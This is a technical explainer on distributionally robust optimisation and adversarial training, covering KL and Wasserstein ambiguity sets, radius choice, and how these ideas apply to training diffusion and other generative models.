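# Distributionally robust training objectives for generative models

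## How generative models are trained, and what adversarial training is

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to fit a model when its training data may differ from the data it will be used on. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution. DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the training distribution. Adversarial training moves each example to the nearby position where the loss is highest and fits the model to the moved examples. The two methods are similar and in some cases equivalent. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, regressions and business decisions. How far it applies to generative models, which produce images, sound and text, depends on how those models are trained.

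A generative model is a probability distribution that a neural network has learned from examples. The developer collects data, say a million photographs, and treats them as independent draws from an unknown distribution P. The network has adjustable parameters θ and defines a second distribution p_θ. Training changes θ to bring p_θ close to P. Generating a photograph means drawing a sample from p_θ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that only some types of model also allow us to compute p_θ(x), the probability of a particular image x. This is the main reason training methods differ.

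### Log-loss

Where p_θ(x) is computable, the standard loss on one example is the log-loss, −log p_θ(x). It is small when the model gives the example a high probability and grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. Maximum-likelihood training minimises its average over the data. Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside the average shows what this achieves:

E_P[−log p_θ(x)] = E_P[log(P(x)/p_θ(x))] + E_P[−log P(x)] = KL(P‖p_θ) + H(P).

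The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from p_θ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The second term is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the data are. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the average log-loss is 1.204 (with natural logarithms). Of this, 0.511 is the model's error and 0.693 is the entropy of the coin, which training cannot reduce. Since H(P) does not depend on θ, the same θ minimises both the average log-loss and KL(P‖p_θ). This holds only because P is fixed, since replacing P with another distribution Q can change the entropy too.

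The order of the arguments matters. For the coin, KL(P‖p_θ) is 0.511, but KL(p_θ‖P) is 0.368. With P first, a model that gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data has an infinite loss, so maximum likelihood pushes the model to cover everything in the training distribution, even if that means spreading its probability thinly.

Language models compute p_θ(x) by multiplying the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Normalising flows generate x by passing simple random noise through an invertible function, and compute p_θ(x) from the density of the noise, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes space. A variational autoencoder generates x from a hidden variable z, so p_θ(x) is an integral over z, which takes too much computation to evaluate. Training instead maximises the variational bound, E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)),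 where q(z|x) is a second network's approximation to the distribution of z given x. The bound never exceeds log p_θ(x), and the gap between them is the error in this approximation, measured by KL divergence.

### Diffusion models and the score

Diffusion models, which generate images, audio and other data, learn the score instead of the density p_θ(x). The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the data point x. At each point in the space of images, it is a vector pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Learning the score avoids the need to normalize the density. A network can easily output a positive number for each image, but turning those numbers into a probability density requires dividing by their total over all possible images, which is infeasible to compute. This total does not depend on x, so it disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm.

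Nobody can read the score of P off a data set, so training goes by way of noise. Take a clean example x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t ε.

The index t sets the noise level. In the common version, a_t² + σ_t² = 1, and as t rises, a_t shrinks towards 0 and σ_t grows towards 1, so x_t becomes almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and is trained to predict ε. The loss is the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², averaged over examples, noise levels and draws of the noise. This method is called denoising score matching, and training with it is no harder than regression.

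It yields the score for the following reason. If x_0 is fixed, x_t is Gaussian with mean a_t x_0 and variance σ_t², and the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − a_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. With x_0 = 1, a_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, for instance, x_t is 1.1 and the gradient is −0.83, an arrow back towards the clean value. In reality many different clean images could have led to the same x_t. The score of the noised data is the average of their arrows, weighted by how likely each image is given x_t, so

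score at x_t = −E[ε | x_t]/σ_t.

The noise prediction that minimizes expected squared error is this conditional average, E[ε | x_t]. A network that predicts the noise well has therefore learned the score, up to the known factor −1/σ_t.

Sampling runs the noising backwards. It starts from pure noise and repeats the update

x_{t−1} = (1/ρ_t) · (x_t − ((1 − ρ_t²)/σ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + fresh noise, with ρ_t = a_t/a_{t−1}.

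Each step removes a little of the predicted noise, rescales the image, and adds a little fresh noise, in an amount fixed in advance for each noise level. The steps have to be small because the update assumes that the less noisy image, given the noisier one, follows a Gaussian, which is roughly true only when the two noise levels are close. Lai and colleagues put the typical number of steps at 1,000 for the original method, and each step runs the network on the previous step's output. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) puts the number in the hundreds and lists several ways to reduce it.

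Noise prediction is less directly tied to likelihood than log-loss is. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the score-matching loss plus a constant is an upper bound on the average log-loss. Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) consider this a defect, because minimizing an upper bound may not find the model with the highest likelihood. Their paper, *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models*, proposes a training objective that approximates the likelihood itself. The plain squared error above also drops the weights, so in practice even the bound is only approximate. A result about a diffusion model's worst-case log-loss therefore doesn't automatically apply to its worst-case training loss, or vice versa.

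### Why anyone wants a worst case

Log-loss and noise prediction are both averages over the training distribution, and the usual objection to such averages predates generative models. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out that the true distribution is rarely known precisely and that the best decision for an estimated distribution can be sensitive to errors in the estimate. This effect is called overfitting in machine learning and the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

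When data are scarce, the effect is extreme in generative models. Suppose n distinct training examples stand in for P. By the identity for log-loss, the distribution that minimizes the loss on discrete data puts probability 1/n on each training example and zero on everything else. Diffusion models have the same problem. The best noise predictor for n examples corresponds to the exact score of a mixture of n Gaussians, one centered on each (rescaled) example, and a sampler that follows it down to zero noise lands on a training image. The loss itself does not prevent this, but real networks usually stop short of it because their capacity and training are limited.

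The data a model is used on may also differ from its training data. A developer may train a medical image model on scans from one hospital and deploy it at another, or train a language model mostly on English when its users write in Swahili. The average training loss weights each group by its share of the training data. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its log-loss rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.02, which a drop of just over 0.02 in the loss on the other 99% would outweigh. If that group makes up half of the users, the average loss across users rises by about 1.

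A third reason applies only to models that generate in steps. A diffusion network trains on real images with Gaussian noise added, but during sampling its input is its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A mistake at step 900 becomes part of the input to the hundreds of steps that follow. This mismatch between training and sampling is usually called exposure bias. Language models have a similar problem, because each token they produce becomes context for the next. A network that performs well on inputs slightly outside the training distribution should let fewer of these errors grow.

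All three reasons support guarding against some nearby distribution or input more strongly than they support guarding against the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that a pure worst-case approach can be too conservative for practical use. How conservative it is depends on the size and shape of the allowed neighbourhood.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training comes from image classification. In the 2010s researchers found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence as a single optimisation problem:

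minimise over θ: E_{(x,y)∼P} [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ_θ(x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct label, ℓ_θ is the loss on one example, δ is the change to the image and r is the largest permitted size of that change. Training finds the highest loss that a permitted change can produce for each image, and minimises the average of these losses. The label stays the same, on the assumption that a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. A generative model trained with log-loss has no label to keep fixed. Its target is the example itself, so changing the example also changes the target.

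For a neural network the inner maximum has no formula, and training approximates it by climbing the loss as a function of the input. The cheapest approach takes one step. Close to x the loss is roughly linear with some gradient g, and if each pixel may change by at most r, a linear function is highest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its own slope. That gives x + r·sign(g), the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues preferred a sequence of smaller steps, projected gradient descent (PGD; the descent is on the negative of the loss):

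1. Start from a random point within distance r of the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image has left the permitted neighbourhood, project it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update θ by an ordinary training step at the point reached.

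The last step treats the moved image as ordinary data and ignores that the worst point depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss at the attacked images fell steadily during training.

Each repetition of the inner loop takes a forward and a backward run through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Mądry and colleagues used 7 repetitions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 40 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, so by this count training took about 8 and 41 times as much computation as usual. Using one step takes much less computation, but when r was large, networks trained against one-step attacks learned to handle those particular attacks and had no resistance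 to PGD.

Even PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will seldom find a much higher loss, though they acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could exist. The inner loop therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a model may be less robust than this measure suggests.

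Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly. These results are from 2017 and don't reflect the current state of the art, but generative models may also have a tradeoff between ordinary and worst-case performance.

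The word "adversarial" has another meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator G, which turns random noise z into samples, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. They play the game

min over G, max over D: E_P[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Lai and colleagues, like many others, also call GAN training adversarial training. It is also a minimum over a maximum, but the maximum is over the weights of a second network, the discriminator, and the real examples are not perturbed. For a fixed generator and the best discriminator against it, the objective measures the difference between P and the generator's distribution (it equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus log 4). The target of a GAN is therefore P, as in maximum likelihood, and the objective does not protect the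 model against a distribution other than P. From here on, adversarial training means the method with perturbed inputs.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

DRO takes the worst case over a set of distributions called the ambiguity set. This set is usually a ball of radius r around P, so DRO needs a distance between distributions, whereas adversarial training needs only a distance between images. The choice of distance determines which distributions are in the ball.

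In DRO, the KL divergence normally takes the alternative distribution Q as its first argument: KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(x)/P(x))]. It compares probabilities point by point, so if Q gives any probability to a region where P has none, the divergence is infinite, however close that region is to the data.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution, Q, into another, P. Kuhn and colleagues describe it with two piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other. The plan's total is the sum of each amount moved times d^p, where d is the distance it moves and p ≥ 1 is a chosen exponent. W_p(Q, P) is the p-th root of the lowest total any plan can achieve. A larger p gives more weight to long moves, and as p goes to infinity, only the longest move counts. This limit is the W∞ distance, the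 smallest r such that Q can be turned into P without moving any mass further than r.

If P puts all its probability on 0 and Q puts all of its probability on 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is infinite because Q has probability where P has none. It would still be infinite if the shift were only 0.0001. The only transport plan moves all the probability by 0.1, so W_p = (0.1^p)^(1/p) = 0.1 for every finite p, and W∞ is also 0.1.

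The Wasserstein distances W_p differ when some pieces of mass move farther than others. If P has all its mass at 0 and Q moves 1% of it to 1, then W_1 is 0.01, W_2 is 0.1, W_10 is about 0.63 and W∞ is 1. A W_2 ball of radius 0.1 around P contains Q, and it also contains the distribution that moves only 0.01% of the mass to 10. A W∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes both because no piece of mass can move farther than 0.1. Adversarial training likewise sets one limit on how far each example can move.

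## What distributionally robust optimisation means

With a distance between distributions in hand, the DRO problem fits on one line:

min over θ, sup over Q in the ambiguity set: E_Q[ℓ_θ(x)].

For each candidate θ, the inner problem is to find the distribution Q in the set with the highest expected loss. The supremum (sup) is that highest loss, or the value that the expected losses approach if no distribution reaches it. The outer problem is to choose the θ that makes this worst-case loss lowest. Researchers often picture the inner problem as an adversary who sees the model and then chooses Q.

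If the ambiguity set contains only P, DRO is ordinary training. If it contains the distribution the model will be used on, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's loss on that distribution. DRO gives no guarantee for distributions outside the set, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on which distributions the set contains.

### Where the idea comes from

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO in operations research back to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, about a newsvendor who has to buy papers before knowing how many people will want one. Scarf assumed that the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance.

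In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber studied a related problem, in which some of the data in a sample come from an arbitrary contaminating distribution. He later coined the term "distributional robustness". Outlier-robust training also deals with contamination in the training data. Control engineers, meanwhile, were designing controllers that keep a system stable when its real parameters differ from those in their model. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted these methods to choosing policy when the model of the economy may be wrong.

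Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so Scarf's kind of ambiguity set always contains some that a good data set would rule out. In the 2010s many researchers switched to balls around a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of n training examples. The radius of a ball can shrink as data accumulate.

### Reweighting the data

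A KL ball contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r. Such a Q has no probability where P has none, so the adversary can make some examples more common and others rarer, but cannot add new ones.

The worst case has a formula. Suppose that the adversary has no fixed radius and instead pays a price λ > 0 per unit of divergence, so that it maximises E_Q[ℓ] − λ KL(Q‖P). Define the exponentially tilted distribution

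Q_λ(x) = P(x) e^{ℓ(x)/λ} / Z, where Z = E_P[e^{ℓ(x)/λ}],

and assume that Z is finite. Splitting log(Q/P) into log(Q/Q_λ) + log(Q_λ/P) and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q_λ) + E_Q[ℓ]/λ − log Z.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[ℓ] − λ KL(Q‖P) = λ log Z − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ).

On the right, Q appears only in the last term, which is zero when Q = Q_λ and negative otherwise. The tilted distribution is therefore the adversary's best choice. The same identity handles a fixed radius, because it implies that every Q in the ball has E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λr + λ log Z, whatever λ is. The tightest of these bounds is exact:

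sup over KL(Q‖P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ] = inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[e^{ℓ/λ}] }.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for KL and a family of similar divergences whenever r > 0. The right-hand side is the dual problem, which requires searching over one number instead of all distributions in the ball.

If one example's loss exceeds another's by λ, tilting raises its relative weight by a factor of e, about 2.7. A larger radius r means a smaller λ, which concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest loss. When r is small, the worst-case expected loss is roughly E_P[ℓ] + √(2r·Var_P(ℓ)), so a small KL ball penalises variation in the loss across examples.

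Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a related method from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. It is also a worst case over reweightings, in which the adversary may multiply the probability of any example by at most 1/α. The adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst examples by the full 1/α and drops the rest, whereas the KL adversary changes weights gradually. CVaR also appears in the worst case over a total variation ball, where the adversary can move at most a fraction r of the total probability. The adversary takes this fraction from the examples with the lowest losses and puts it on the example with the highest, so the worst case is r times the highest loss plus (1 − r) times the CVaR with α = 1 − r.

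When P stands for a finite sample, all these sets contain only reweightings of that sample. Reweighting a million photographs, for example, gives no probability to a new photograph. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero.

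Swapping the arguments gives the ball KL(P‖Q) ≤ r, which allows Q to put probability on points outside the data, at any distance. With r = 0.1, Q can keep 90.5% of its probability on P and put the other 9.5% anywhere.

### Moving the data

Wasserstein balls also contain distributions that put probability on points outside the reference distribution's support, so they can contain the true distribution even when the reference is a finite sample. This gives the adversary far more options. Duality reduces the problem to a separate search around each data point, but for a general neural network nobody can compute the worst case exactly.

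If the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, moving the distribution by a W_1 distance of r can raise the expected loss by at most rL. The bound is infinite if there is no limit on how steep the loss can be. Kuhn and colleagues note that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. In those cases, DRO amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the steepness of the loss.

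*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies sets in which the adversary does both, first reweighting the examples and then moving them at a cost. The dual is the KL formula above, with each example's loss replaced by the highest value of loss minus moving cost that the adversary can reach from that example.

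### Mixing named groups

A developer who knows which groups matter can define the ambiguity set without a distance. Suppose the data divide into groups, such as languages or hospitals, with distributions P_1, …, P_k. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures w_1P_1 + … + w_kP_k. Expected loss is linear in the weights, so the worst mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest expected loss, and DRO minimises the highest expected loss across the groups.

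The proportions within each group stay fixed, so the adversary cannot pick out a few mislabelled or garbled examples, as it can in a KL ball. However, someone has to define the groups and label the data. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call collecting demographic labels expensive and ethically fraught.

### The same data under different sets

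A small example shows how much the choice matters. Let P put half its probability on 0 and half on 2, and let the loss be x². The two losses are 0 and 4, and the expected loss is 2.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case distribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | half at 0, half at 2 | 2 |
| KL(Q‖P) ≤ 0.1 | 28% at 0, 72% at 2 | 2.88 |
| All mixtures of the groups {0} and {2} | everything at 2 | 4 |
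| W∞ ≤ 1 | half at 1, half at 3 | 5 |
| W_2 ≤ 1 | half at 0, half at 3.41 | 5.83 |
| W_1 ≤ 1 | none reaches the supremum | unbounded |

For the KL ball, let q be the probability of 2. The adversary raises q until q log(2q) + (1 − q) log(2(1 − q)) = 0.1, which gives q ≈ 0.720 and a worst-case expected loss of 4 × 0.720 = 2.88. The dual gives the same value, since the best λ is about 4.24 and λr + λ log Z = 0.42 + 2.46. The expected loss cannot exceed 4 for a KL ball of any radius, because 4 is the loss at 2, the worst point in the data.

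In the W∞ ball, every piece of probability mass may move by up to 1. The adversary moves the mass at 2 to 3 and the mass at 0 to 1 (or −1), so the expected loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

The W_2 ball limits the average squared movement to 1, so the adversary can move some points further than others. Let X be a draw from P and X + D the same draw after the move. The root mean square of X is √2 and that of D is at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of X + D is at most √2 + 1, so the expected loss is at most (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83. The adversary reaches this bound by leaving 0 where it is and moving 2 to 2 + √2, which makes the average squared movement ½ × (√2)² = 1.

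The W_1 ball limits only the average distance that probability moves. Moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 100 reaches this limit and adds 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the expected loss. Moving 0.1% to 1,000 also reaches the limit, but adds 1,000. The loss grows with the square of the distance, while the average grows only in proportion to it, so the supremum is infinite. It remains infinite for any smaller positive radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show with an almost identical example. With the loss |x|, whose slope is at most 1, the same W_1 ball raises the expected loss from 1 to at most 2.

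The choice of set also changes which model DRO selects. Let P put 90% on 0 and 10% on 2, and choose a single number θ to minimise the worst case of (x − θ)². Ordinary training chooses the mean, 0.2. A KL ball with r = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the share of 2s to about 26%, and the best θ rises to 0.51. A W∞ ball with r = 0.1 lowers the best θ to 0.12. The adversary pushes every point 0.1 further from θ, which adds 0.2·|x − θ| plus a constant to each loss. The median minimises average absolute distance, so the extra term moves θ towards the median, which is 0 here. With a W_2 ball, the worst case is (s + r)², where s is the root mean square distance from θ. The mean minimises this at every radius, so θ stays at 0.2.

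All three answers are robust in the technical sense. But in this example, a developer who picks a W∞ ball to protect a rare group would serve that group worse than with ordinary training.

### Choosing the radius

The right radius depends on the ball's purpose. If the ball guards against sampling error, the radius should shrink as the dataset grows. If it guards against a change in distribution between training and use, the radius has to be based on knowledge of the application, because we can't estimate the size of that change from more samples of P.

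Theory has a standard answer for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take a W_1 ball around the empirical distribution of n examples in m dimensions and choose the radius

r_n = (log(c_1/β) / (c_2 n))^{1/max(m, 2)},

where β is the acceptable probability of failure and c_1 and c_2 are constants that depend on the dimension and the tails of the distribution. The formula holds for large n and m ≠ 2, if the tails of P fall off exponentially. With probability at least 1 − β, the true distribution then lies in the ball, so the model's true expected loss is no higher than the worst-case loss that training has computed. Statisticians call this a finite-sample guarantee because it doesn't require n to go to infinity.

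In high dimensions this radius is too large to be useful. Halving it takes about 2^m times as much data, and even a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has m = 3,072. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves consider it over-conservative, because the constants are loose, the formula does not depend on the values of the observed data, and the bound on the loss can hold even when the true distribution is outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping one that works on held-out data.

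Later theory requires only that the worst-case loss exceed the true loss for the models under consideration, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reviews this work, including results showing that a radius proportional to 1/√n suffices for structured cases such as linear models, and a 2023 analysis by Rui Gao that gives finite-sample guarantees independent of the dimension. The 1/√n rate also appears in simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026), where the cross-validated radius, the best-performing radius and the radius needed for a valid bound all fell roughly as 1/√n over sample sizes from 10 to 10,000.

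The result for divergence balls is even better. According to Kuhn and colleagues, when n is large and r shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the ball KL(P‖Q) ≤ r around the empirical distribution gives the least conservative confidence bound on an expected loss. By the variance approximation above, this radius adds a margin of order √(Var(ℓ)/n), which is about the size of a standard error. So DRO that guards against sampling error need not be more cautious than a confidence interval.

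Other recent work sets the radius from the data. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, replaces the empirical distribution at the centre with the output of a predictive model, uses a second model to predict the radius, and corrects that prediction on held-out cases so that the ball contains the true distribution as often as required. In tests on newsvendor problems, portfolios and real financial data, learned and calibrated sets could make the bounds more reliable, but they did not necessarily give smaller radii or better decisions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) offers a starting point that takes less work. Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how much margin a prediction needs. That margin can suggest a scale for the radius, but it does not guarantee that the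 true distribution is inside the ball.

None of these methods chooses a radius to account for a change in the data distribution. Cross-validation on held-out samples from P is counterproductive for this purpose, because it selects for low loss on P regardless of the loss on other distributions.

For a fixed radius, statistical theory can bound the gap between the worst case computed from a sample and the worst case for the whole population. Birrell and Shen prove such a bound for supervised learning when losses lie between 0 and some maximum B. With a sample of size n, the best achievable worst-case loss differs from its population value, in a given direction, by more than a complexity term plus ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²n/B²). The complexity term measures how flexible the class of models is, and under suitable assumptions it vanishes as n grows. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02,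 the probability is at most about 0.03%. The bound addresses the worry that an adversary with a fixed radius will exploit quirks of the sample, but not the complaint that the radius is too large. It also doesn't cover maximum-likelihood training without further assumptions, because log-loss has no maximum.

### Generative models as the adversary

A generative model can appear in either the outer minimisation or the inner maximisation of a DRO problem. When a developer trains the generative model itself to be robust, it is the model p_θ in the outer minimisation, and the aim is to generate well under unfavourable data. Several papers instead use a generative model in the inner maximisation to represent Q. The model that becomes robust is then a classifier or a forecaster, and the developer may discard the generative model afterwards.

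The attraction is a more realistic adversary. A KL ball lets the adversary raise the weight of any set of difficult examples, including ones with nothing in common but bad labels. A language model with limited capacity has to find some pattern that the difficult examples share. Michel and colleagues call their version parametric DRO (P-DRO). It works as follows:

1. Fit a language model q_0 to the labelled training texts by maximum likelihood, and start the adversary q from a copy of it.
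2. Train the classifier on real examples, giving each one the weight q(x, y)/q_0(x, y).
3. Train the adversary on the same examples by maximum likelihood, with weights proportional to e^{ℓ/τ}, where ℓ is the classifier's current loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each batch of data.

Step 3 fits the adversary to the exponentially tilted distribution, with a fixed temperature τ in place of λ. The classifier trains only on real texts, so a mediocre language model does little harm. To make step 3 stable, Michel and colleagues reverse the direction of a KL divergence, which they admit is a crude approximation. The reversal helped considerably in a two-dimensional test problem, where the unmodified game diverged every time.

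In their main controlled experiment, they added "so," to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones, which let a classifier do well by looking for the prefix. Ordinary training reached 95.1% average accuracy but only 2.2% on the worst of the four combinations of label and prefix. Reweighting in an ordinary KL ball raised worst-group accuracy to 28.1%, and P-DRO raised it to 35.0%, while its average accuracy fell to 84.2%. A method that knew the groups reached 67.7% on the worst group. P-DRO therefore achieved about half the worst-group improvement that group labels gave, though its results varied considerably between runs.

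On 25,000 tweets labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2% to 69.1% with no loss of average accuracy. Each group was a combination of toxicity label and English dialect, and the classifier received no dialect labels. On a second set of 100,000 tweets, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.6% to 30.3%, and average accuracy fell by less than two points.

The rule for choosing the final model mattered as much as the training. Michel and colleagues' film-review classifier had a worst-group accuracy of zero when they chose the final version by its average accuracy on validation data, and about 32% when they chose it by its loss against the adversaries saved during training.

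P-DRO's adversary still only reweights the original data, so it can't test the classifier on new kinds of data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) removes this limit. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that a diffusion model or variational autoencoder can produce while the model's training loss on the original data stays below a threshold. For a diffusion model, that loss is the weighted error in noise prediction. A low loss keeps KL(P‖Q) low, up to terms that do not depend on the model's parameters, and this direction of the divergence allows new points.

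To find the worst case, the method adjusts the diffusion model so that its samples raise the forecaster's loss, and adds a penalty that grows whenever the noise-prediction error exceeds the threshold. It then draws a data set from the adjusted model, trains the forecaster on it and repeats the process.

Wen and Yang trained forecasters of hourly electricity emissions on Californian data from 2023 and 2024, and tested them on earlier Californian years and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The mean squared error, averaged over 14 test sets, was 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0342 for Wasserstein DRO, 0.0288 for KL DRO, 0.0259 for P-DRO and 0.0163 for their new method. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) had already reported the 0.0163 result for a version of the method limited to diffusion models.

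Fine-tuning the forecaster on ordinary diffusion samples, with no adversary, gave an error of 0.0271, lower than with either KL or Wasserstein DRO. More than half of the improvement over ordinary training may therefore come from the extra synthetic data, and the rest from the search for a worst case.

The theory also doesn't fully support the claim that the worst cases are realistic. A bound on KL(P‖Q) still permits a few per cent of the probability to land anywhere, as the 9.5% example showed. If the generated worst cases look plausible, that is probably because of the network's architecture and the pretrained model from which the search can start, neither of which appears in the bound.

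## When a worst-case distribution amounts to worst-case inputs

Adversarial training and DRO over a W∞ ball are the same problem. Let

ℓ_r(x) = sup over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ℓ_θ(x′)

be the highest loss within distance r of x. Under mild conditions,

sup over W∞(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ_θ(x)] = E_P[ℓ_r(x)].

The two sides are equal for every θ, so DRO, which minimises the left side, and adversarial training, which minimises the right, have the same solutions. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for data in a closed, bounded set and a loss that is upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. They credit the result to Gao and co-authors, who found it in 2017 for discrete P and later extended it to general P.

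### The proof

Let Q be any distribution in the ball. A coupling of P and Q, also called a transport plan, is a joint distribution of pairs (X, X′) in which X follows P and X′ follows Q. The W∞ distance is the infimum, over all couplings, of the largest distance between X and X′. Some coupling always attains this infimum, by a theorem that *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relies on. Since Q is in the ball, that coupling satisfies ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ r with probability 1, and therefore ℓ_θ(X′) ≤ ℓ_r(X) with probability 1. Taking expectations gives E_Q[ℓ_θ] ≤ E_P[ℓ_r], so no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above E_P[ℓ_r].

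We still need a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is E_P[ℓ_r(X)]. Let ψ(x) be a point with the highest loss within distance r of x, and let Q* be the distribution of ψ(X). The coupling (X, ψ(X)) moves nothing further than r, so Q* is in the ball. Its expected loss is E_P[ℓ_θ(ψ(X))] = E_P[ℓ_r(X)], which completes the proof. The worst-case distribution is therefore the distribution of the adversarial examples. In the two-point example above, ψ moves 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, which gives the table's value of 5.

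A distribution in the ball can also split the mass at one point and send the parts to different places, which ψ cannot do. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares adversaries that use a fixed map, move each point at random, or pick any Q in the ball. For upper semicontinuous losses, all of them reach the same worst-case loss, so splitting mass does not increase it.

The theorem holds for any P, including the empirical distribution of a training set. But a W∞ ball around a training set rarely contains the distribution the data came from, unless r is very large. Suppose the true distribution puts half its mass near 0 and half near 10, and a sample of 1,000 has 501 points near 0 and 499 near 10. Matching the two requires moving 0.1% of the mass a distance of about 10, so the W∞ distance is about 10. The W_1 distance is only about 0.01, ignoring the spread within each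 cluster. Adversarial training is thus a form of DRO, but at the small radii people use, it lacks DRO's usual guarantee against sampling error.

### When the equality fails

The proof assumed that every point has a worst neighbour, which can fail. Let P put all its mass on 0, let r = 1, and let the loss be x for x < 1 and 0 from 1 onwards. Within distance 1 of 0, the loss gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals it. The equality still holds, because the adversary can move the mass to 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but no distribution attains the worst case. This cannot happen if the loss is upper semicontinuous.

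A more technical problem is that E_P[ℓ_r] may not exist. We normally assign probabilities only to Borel sets, which include all intervals and every set built from them by countably many unions and complements. Pydi and Jog show that for any r > 0 there is a Borel set A such that the points within r of A do not form a Borel set. If the loss is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, ℓ_r is 1 on the enlarged set, so the right side of the theorem is undefined when only Borel sets have probabilities. For data in Euclidean space, using the larger class of Lebesgue-measurable sets solves the problem, and Pydi and Jog prove the equality in that setting for every non-negative measurable loss. They say that neglecting this issue has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work. The issue doesn't arise for a neural network whose loss is continuous in its input.

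The other conditions matter more in practice. The proof treats the loss as a fixed function of one example. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the mean of Q, so that its average is the variance of Q. Let P put 75% on 0 and 25% on 2, with r = 1. The largest variance in the ball is 3, which the adversary reaches by moving 0 to −1 and 2 to 3. If we hold the mean at its original value of 0.5 and look for the worst neighbour of each point, the moves are the same, but the average loss is 3.25. The answers differ because the moves shift the mean to 0, which the second calculation ignores. Some objectives for generative models also have a loss that depends on Q. KL(Q‖p_θ) contains log Q(x), and the true score of the noised data changes when the data do.

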